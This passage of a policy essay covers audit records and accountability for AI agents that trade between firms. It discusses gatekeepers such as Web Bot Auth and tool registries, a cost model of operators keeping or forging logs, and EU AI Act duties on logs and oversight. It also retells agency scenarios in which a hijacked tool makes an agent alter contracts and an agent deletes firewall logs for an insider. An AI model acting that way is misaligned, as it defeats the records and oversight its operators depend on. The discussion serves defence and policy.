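| Certificate Transparency | At first, one large browser maker | That logs have promised to publish the certificate | Visitors see a warning instead of the site |
| Email authentication | A few large mailbox providers | That the named domain really sent the message | The message bounces or goes to spam |
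| STIR/SHAKEN | Thousands of carriers, under FCC rules | Which carrier signed, but not whether its grade is true | A delisted carrier loses its direct routes, but an unsigned call may still get through |
| Robots.txt | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

In the two clear successes, a program could check the condition directly and quickly, without relying on anyone's judgment. For example, it could check whether a certificate came with enough valid promises. Carriers can check a signature just as quickly, but it can't show them what another company knows about its customer, which is the fact they care about.

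A standard is also easier to make binding when fewer companies have to enforce it or comply with it. Google could set one rule for all of Gmail, but US phone calls pass through a great many companies, and one lenient carrier can be enough to let a robocaller in. Small senders and carriers also find it harder to change their systems than large ones. Certificate Transparency largely avoided this difficulty because a small number of certificate issuers could comply on behalf of millions of websites.

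A gatekeeper's refusal must also cause a serious loss for those who don't comply. An online shop that Chrome blocks over its certificate loses most of its visitors until it fixes the certificate, but a scraper that ignores robots.txt still gets the pages.

Four cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributes, and the successful ones also required less. Making somebody publish a certificate is easier than making them tell the truth about a customer. For agents, this suggests that "attach a receipt from a transparency log" could work as a condition of entry, but "have a person review every booking" would probably fail as grade A did, because C could state that someone had reviewed the booking even if nobody had.

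### A small model of an operator's choice

Suppose an operator's dealings with others are worth V a year. If it keeps the required records, it pays a cost c and is left with V − c. If it doesn't, it loses a share s of its dealings but gains an amount g from staying unlogged, for instance because customers cannot prove that it broke their instructions. It is then left with (1 − s)V + g. Complying is the better choice if

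V − c > (1 − s)V + g

which simplifies to

s·V > c + g

An operator with V = €50,000, c = €2,000 and nothing to hide (g = 0) complies once s passes 4%, since 4% of €50,000 is €2,000. If staying unlogged is worth €30,000 to it, it complies only once s passes 64%, since c and g then add up to €32,000. A few gatekeepers can therefore persuade honest operators to comply, but far more are needed to persuade operators with something to hide, whose records matter most.

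Cheaper software doesn't close this gap. If developers build record-keeping into the standard tools and c falls to €200, the honest operator complies once 0.4% refuse to deal with it otherwise, but the other operator still doesn't comply until 60.4% refuse. If g exceeds €48,000, that second operator won't comply even if everyone refuses to deal with it.

The share s depends on how easily C can replace the gatekeepers that refuse it, so it can differ from the share of gatekeepers that refuse. If nine out of ten freight companies refuse C but C can move all its bookings to the tenth at the same price, s is close to zero. Refusal by one company that C cannot replace may raise s more than refusal by the other nine together.

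The model leaves out false compliance. C could send a forged record, keep all its customers and still collect g. Suppose forging costs nothing, and an operator that gets caught loses all its dealings. If q is the chance of being caught, the forger can expect (1 − q)V + g, so honesty pays only if

q·V > c + g

This is the same formula with q in place of s. Even if every gatekeeper demanded records, the operator with €30,000 to gain would forge them unless its chance of being caught exceeded 64%. STIR/SHAKEN shows what can happen when that chance is low. Gatekeepers therefore need evidence from someone other than the operator, such as a receipt signed by its customer.

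The model also assumes that exclusion lasts. An operator that can return the next day under a new name loses much less than s·V. The model treats gatekeepers as fixed too, although enforcing the standard can cost them business. A freight company that turns away unlogged agents loses their bookings to competitors that accept them, much as Chrome risked losing users.

### Who could be a gatekeeper for agents

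| Possible gatekeeper | What it can check today | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Which account rents the server | Whether anyone at the operator reviews actions |
| Model provider | Which account uses the model, and the text it sends | Actions that the text does not mention, and work sent to other models |
| Registry of tools or agents | Publisher, signature on the software, declared permissions | What the operator does with the agent or tool afterwards |
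| Website | Which domain signed a request | The person behind the agent, and the operator's records |
| Payment network | Whether a recognised agent is paying, and for which customer | How the agent chose what to buy |
| Large corporate buyer | Whatever its suppliers agree to show | Subcontractors that a supplier keeps quiet about |

Only the corporate buyer can readily find out whether an operator keeps an audit trail. Other gatekeepers mostly check identity, which is still useful because they have to recognise an operator before they can exclude it.

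Cloud platforms and model providers can cut off an agent completely by closing the operator's account. They could also require record-keeping in their contracts. Model providers can see more of what an agent does than cloud platforms can, because they receive its text. But each provider sees only part of the agent's work if the operator spreads it over several companies' models, as the person behind the MJ Rathbun agent did.

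Registries can impose conditions before anyone uses a tool. In *MCP security isn't inevitable*, Stanley describes Microsoft's plans for a Windows registry of MCP servers. To list a server, a developer would have to sign its code, declare the privileges it needs, pass security tests and accept limits on changing a tool's definition without notice. If Windows let agents use only listed servers by default, developers would have a strong reason to meet these requirements. Stanley adds that registries need a fast way to withdraw a tool after someone finds a problem.

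Another finding that Stanley cites shows the need for such a gate. The security company BlueRock analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and suggested that about 37% might share one type of flaw, which can let an outsider reach a firm's internal network through the server. Stanley cautions that the exact share can be disputed. An automatic test at the registry could catch many such flaws, but it would not show whether C keeps records of the tools it uses.

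Payment networks have begun to define their own checks. Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and a type of check called "Know Your Agent", modelled on banks' checks of new customers. According to the Japanese edition of Akamai's post, Visa's protocol authenticates the agent and passes the customer's identity and payment details to the merchant, but these systems will take time and investment from everyone involved. A card network could in principle require an audit record with each purchase, as it already requires other data. But many business orders, perhaps including A's €60,000 order, don't go through a card network.

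The remaining gatekeepers are buyers. A large manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers could require in its contracts that the suppliers' agents return signed receipts, and that the suppliers require the same of anyone they hire. B would then need a receipt from C that includes the 1 March deadline before it could send A a valid quote. This is the most direct way to reach an operator that A doesn't know, but a firm that buys 300 pumps once a year may not have enough influence to impose such terms.

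### How websites can demand signed requests

Websites are the gatekeepers with the most developed tools, partly because automated traffic costs them money. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half the traffic reaching those sites is now automated. It sells site owners tools to identify agents, turn them away or charge them.

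A site deciding which agents to admit needs a more reliable way to identify them than the names they give themselves. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for doing this. If C's agent visited the freight company's website, the check would work as follows.

1. C creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. C's agent signs parts of each request with the private key and adds a header that shows where to find the public key.
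3. The freight company, or a network such as Cloudflare or Akamai that protects its site, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The company's own policy then decides what happens to the request. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* lists the options as allowing, challenging, delaying or blocking it.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, stresses that the site can verify which service sent a request instead of taking the sender's word for it. The check is automatic, like Chrome's, and an impostor cannot pass it without the private key. But a valid signature shows only that the sender holds the key for that domain. C could buy a new domain for a few euros, so sites also need to know which domains to trust. Cloudflare keeps a directory of known bots and agents for this purpose. It had more than 800 entries in November 2026, with about 50 new applications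 a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

The standard, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (September 2026), is still a draft. Google is testing signatures on some requests from one of its agents and, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, advises websites to keep relying on older checks, such as network addresses, for now. A site that refused every unsigned request today would turn away many legitimate agents, including some of Google's.

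One signature can also cover thousands of people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) illustrates this gap with an example, retold by Biometric Update, of an assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If one of them uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, and the other three lose access too. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, propose that agents also pass on some information about the user, with more of it for riskier actions. Their plan includes a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one user without giving a name. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) explains that a site can use this code to act against a single account behind a shared agent.

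None of these checks concerns audit records. A site could require them, for example by admitting only domains whose operators attach log receipts, but this would first take an agreed receipt for agents' actions. Website owners may also prefer money to oversight. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for access, and Manic (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that identity is optional. A publisher whose main complaint is unpaid use of its articles may accept an anonymous agent that pays.

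### Open models on private computers

An operator can avoid the first two gatekeepers in the table. Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model. If C downloads them and runs its agent on a computer in its own office, it doesn't rent a server from a cloud platform or send text to a model provider, so it has no account that either could close.

But C's agent still needs a freight company's booking system to ship pumps, a bank to get paid, and B to accept its offer. Each of these counterparties can set conditions no matter where the model runs. For trade between businesses, they are therefore more reliable gatekeepers than the suppliers of computing power.

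Gatekeepers are less useful against an agent that needs nobody's cooperation, such as one that publishes on its own blog or breaks into computers. In the model, s stays low for the operators of such agents, and for fraudsters who need only one careless victim, no matter how many respectable firms refuse to deal with them.

### The danger of too much power in few hands

Gatekeepers' power is worrying because if a few companies can shut out operators that keep no records, they can also shut out competitors, critics and anyone who fails to fill in a form. Cloudflare filters traffic, keeps the directory of known agents, sells site owners the tools to charge them and is helping to write the rules. Google co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft and runs agents that will have to follow it. Rijo points out that the coalition taking Cloudflare's identity proposal to the IETF had not named its members. The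 people who planned the IETF's work on Web Bot Auth wanted it to avoid creating new choke points.

Small operators would suffer first, because the cost of record-keeping is partly fixed and weighs more on those with little business. In the model, a hobbyist whose agent's dealings are worth €1,000 a year won't pay €2,000 to comply, even if every service refuses the agent. The hobbyist will give up or move to services that don't require records. Other operators have good reasons to remain anonymous, such as a journalist whose agent collects documents about a powerful company.

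Gatekeepers can also make mistakes or set arbitrary rules. Google permanently classifies a domain as a bulk sender after it reaches the bulk email threshold once, even if it later sends far less. Phone providers that the FCC removed in August 2025 can't file again without express approval from two of its bureaus. That is a high barrier, but at least a public body is responsible for it.

One reply is to have several competing registries, so that an operator refused by one can apply to another. Certificate Transparency has a version of this. When Stark and colleagues studied it, Chrome required promises from at least one log that Google ran and one that it didn't. Competition helps only if websites accept more than one registry, and it can also lower standards. If registries earn their money from the operators they list, the most lenient one may attract the most customers. TRUSTe's privacy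 badges showed how little a lenient certifier's approval can be worth.

Another reply is to scale the conditions to the risk. An agent that reads public pages might need no identity at all, one that books cargo might need a signed request and a receipt, and one that moves large sums might need a verified owner and records kept by an outsider. Google's email rules work roughly this way, with the strictest applying only to bulk senders. Operators will try to stay below any threshold, for instance by splitting one large order into ten small ones. Google makes this harder by adding up all the mail from a domain and its subdomains. A freight company could likewise add up C's bookings over a month, but only if it can tell that they all come from C.

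Users can stay anonymous under some of this gatekeeping. With a code like the Hashed User ID, a site can exclude a misbehaving user without learning who that is. But somebody has to issue the codes and prevent the same person from collecting hundreds of them, and whoever does so becomes another gatekeeper.

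## What the law can require and of whom

A gatekeeper can refuse to deal with an operator, but it cannot fine the operator or force it to hand over its logs. Courts and regulators can do both if they know whom to address. Law binds people and organisations, so it can order A, B or C to keep records, but not A2A, which is a protocol.

The EU's AI Act has rules on both logs and human oversight, and places most of its duties on providers and deployers. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the regulation, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. To meet the definition of an AI system, a system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions. A2A is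 a set of rules for messages and makes no such inferences, so publishing it should not make the Agentic AI Foundation a provider.

Suppose A is a German firm that bought its purchasing agent from a software company. That company is the provider and A is the deployer. B modified its agent and put it into service itself, so B is probably both provider and deployer. C is at least a deployer. But the Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and the pump purchase probably involves none.

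### Which agents count as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, which according to The National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and matters mainly for AI that serves as a safety component of a product needing an outside assessment.

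An agent that orders pumps for a city's water supply fits neither list, so it would not be high-risk, though one that keeps the water pressure within safe limits could be. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified that systems used only for non-safety aspects of service efficiency, automation or convenience are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Agents that fetch quotes, book transport or schedule meetings mostly do work of this kind, so much of the traffic between agents is likely to fall outside the high-risk rules.

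The classification depends on a system's purpose, regardless of how its agents communicate. If A's agent asked B's agent to rank job applicants, the A2A messages would have the same form, but the ranking would fall under the employment category. A provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions and sales material. A firm that adapts a general office agent for a high-risk use itself becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

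A provider can conclude that a system with a use on the list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then document that assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

### What the Act requires for logs and oversight

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use.

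The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

For all other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify what a log must contain. It doesn't mention delegation chains, approvals, hashes or signatures. A log could therefore meet Article 12 without naming the approver, and A could not use such a log to check its rule that an employee must approve every booking.

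Article 19 requires providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. The provider may control the logs if A rents its agent as an online service, but A controls them if it runs the agent on its own machines. Neither article gives a customer further up a delegation chain the right to read the logs.

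The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities.

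This is weaker than a rule that a person must approve each action. The Act comes close to that only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. A stop button on A's agent would also not cancel a booking that C's agent had already made. Article 14 addresses approval fatigue indirectly, since overseers must be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. But reviewers whom a firm has trained about this tendency could still be as inattentive as Anthropic's testers.

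### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the Digital Omnibus came into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Parliament and the Council attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. They did not change the text of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

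Some advice is still based on the old date, including IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, and so are several draft formats for agent logs. Some of these drafts also paraphrase Article 12 as if it prescribed the contents of an agent's record.

Older systems are also exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, if the provider lawfully marketed at least one unit of the same type and model before the new date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Firms update agents often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change.

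The table compares the pump purchase with a case in which the same parties' agents rank job applicants.

| Party | Likely role | Duties on logs and oversight in the pump purchase | Duties if the agents ranked applicants, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Deployer | None under these articles | Keep the logs it controls and assign trained overseers |
| Firm B | Provider and deployer | None under these articles | The same, and design its agent for logging and oversight |
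| Operator C | Deployer, perhaps also provider | None under these articles | Much the same as B, if an authority can find C |
| Volunteer who wrote B's original software | Probably neither | None | Probably none |
| Maintainers of A2A | Neither | None | None |

### The European and international logging standards

Article 12 is general because the EU expects technical standards to supply the details. A firm that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Two standards on logging are in preparation.

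The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets requirements for logging events in AI systems and includes a model of the information to record. ISO has listed it as in the final steps of publication. DIN, the German standards body, listed the European version as a final draft.

The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. It covers terminology, requirements and guidance for logging, mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. It reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft, on 28 May 2026. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply, and the standard does not yet have harmonised status. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) links both texts to Article 12 and stressed in June that neither was final. Sharif presents the Agent Audit Trail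 format as a way to meet Article 12, but a developer who adopts it today gets no presumption of compliance.

### Official guidance

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to work on the same problems. Its draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), invites answers on how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

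NIST plans to produce a voluntary practice guide with examples built in its laboratory from commercially available technology. The project starts with agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control, and leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources" for now. It would therefore help A manage its own purchasing agent but would not cover agents like C. The standards under consideration include MCP but not A2A.

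NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. IDMWORKS, an identity management company, describes three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on how agents authenticate themselves. This work could change what MCP or A2A recommends, but it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the result.

The strictest advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies from the United States (two agencies), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. By that standard, A should think hard before letting an agent commit €60,000. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agencies also want a person to approve any action where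 an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records.

One of the agencies' scenarios concerns a purchasing agent much like A's. A company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity. The company could keep every log that Article 12 calls for and still notice the fraud late. In another scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

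The agencies' document contains recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. They could still matter legally if a customer writes them into a contract, or if a court uses them to judge whether a firm took reasonable care. A government can also set binding rules for its own agencies, as in Australia, where public agencies have to follow the requirements in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*. These include auditable logs that support human review.

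### Operators whom the law struggles to reach

In practice, the law can't be enforced against C until C is identified. Somebody usually knows who C is, such as the freight company that bills C's account or the registrar of C's web domain, and a court may be able to order them to say. That takes time, and it fails if C gave a false name. If C is a person running an agent as a purely personal activity, the AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply. The operator of the MJ Rathbun agent, who called it a social experiment, might have claimed this exemption. Other laws, such as those on defamation or fraud, have no general exception for hobbies.

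The AI Act can still apply if C is abroad, because Article 2 covers providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, is narrower and refers to output "intended" for use there. If B asks C's agent to score a job applicant without mentioning that the employer is German, C is covered by the article but perhaps not by the recital. In EU law the article prevails if the two conflict. Collecting a fine from a firm with no money or staff in the EU is harder, so regulators may find it easier to act against the European firm that used C.

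A volunteer who publishes agent software but runs no agents probably has no duties under these articles. Under the Act, supplying the market means supplying software as part of a commercial activity, even if the software is free. Article 2(12) also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception surprisingly limited, because it does not cover systems marketed or put into service for prohibited or high-risk purposes. It also doesn't cover systems under Article 50, which sets transparency duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. If B turned the volunteer's software into a tool for ranking applicants, B could not rely on the licence to avoid the high-risk rules.

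Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's open-source exemptions recognise the value of open source for research, innovation and growth. They are reasonable, since a volunteer can't know what thousands of strangers will do with the code. But because of them, the Act cannot require the volunteer to build logging into the software or leave it on by default.

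Even if A, B and C each keep a lawful log, A may be unable to find out why the ship was late, because data protection law and confidentiality clauses can stop them from exchanging their logs. B's log may contain personal data about A's employee, and C's may reveal what other customers pay.

Public authorities have more power to obtain records than A does. Deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with them, and under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. That might help an applicant whom the agents had rejected unfairly. In a dispute over late pumps, A would have to ask a court to order disclosure, and do so quickly, because even if the six-month minimum applied, C could delete the log of a February booking in August. Even with all three logs, the court might be unable to match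 the entries if the agents had not passed on a common identifier.

### Making the party that chose C responsible

A may not need C's log to recover its loss. If B promised delivery by 1 March, B is usually liable for the delay under ordinary contract law, even if a subcontractor caused it. B then has to recover the money from C, which gives B a reason to find out who C is and to keep C's signed acceptance of the deadline. This works only if A has B's promise in writing. If the quote read only "shipping included", A and B would be left arguing about whether B accepted the date.

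Legislators could extend this idea to record-keeping by making each deployer responsible for the agents it chooses to deal with. The AI Act already has a limited version of this in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies AI systems, tools, services or components for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to meet its own obligations. The Omnibus allowed authorities to impose fines for breaches of this duty.

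If B's agent ranked applicants with help from C's agent, B would probably need such an agreement, and it could hardly sign one with an operator it couldn't identify. The duty doesn't cover ordinary purchases, nor does it cover third parties that offer tools or services to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Extending it to every exchange between agents would make it much harder for B's agent to find a new shipper online and hire it within seconds, which is one of A2A's purposes.

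### What A could put in a contract

Contracts can impose such conditions today, without waiting for December 2027 and without anyone deciding whether an agent is high-risk. For the pumps, A could ask B to accept terms like these:

- B names every subcontractor before its agent hands over any work.
- B and its subcontractors keep records of the order for three years and pass on A's trace identifier.
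- B obtains a signed receipt for the 1 March deadline from whoever books the ship.
- If there is a dispute, an independent auditor may read the relevant records of all parties without showing them to A.

The last term deals with the logs that nobody is allowed to combine. It lets B and C disclose their records to the auditor without revealing their prices to A, although data protection law still limits what the auditor can receive. A could also ask for proof of human oversight. According to IAPP, good evidence goes beyond an organisational chart and includes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened.

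B has to put the same terms in its own contract with C. If B doesn't, A will find out only when it asks for the receipt.

### Liability when records are missing

Without a special rule, an operator can gain from having no records. Suppose the late pumps cost A €20,000. If C had kept full records, A would have an 80% chance of winning a claim against C, and C's expected payment would be €16,000. If C had no records and A's chance fell to 20%, the expected payment would be €4,000, which is €12,000 less. This saving is part of g, the gain from staying unlogged in the earlier model of an operator's choice.

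A court could remove the incentive by presuming that C was at fault unless C produces records that show otherwise. If the presumption raised A's chance of winning to 95%, C's expected payment would be €19,000, €3,000 more than with full records.

Under a related rule in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It wouldn't help A, because it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or property damage, not firms for late deliveries. It also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

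A presumption against C would be harsh on a small operator that lost its logs by accident, so courts might apply it only where a law or contract had required the records. The presumption would also give C more reason to forge records, since C could escape it by writing a plausible log after A complained. A court would therefore have to give more weight to records that C could not have written alone, such as a receipt signed by B or an entry timestamped by an outside service in February.
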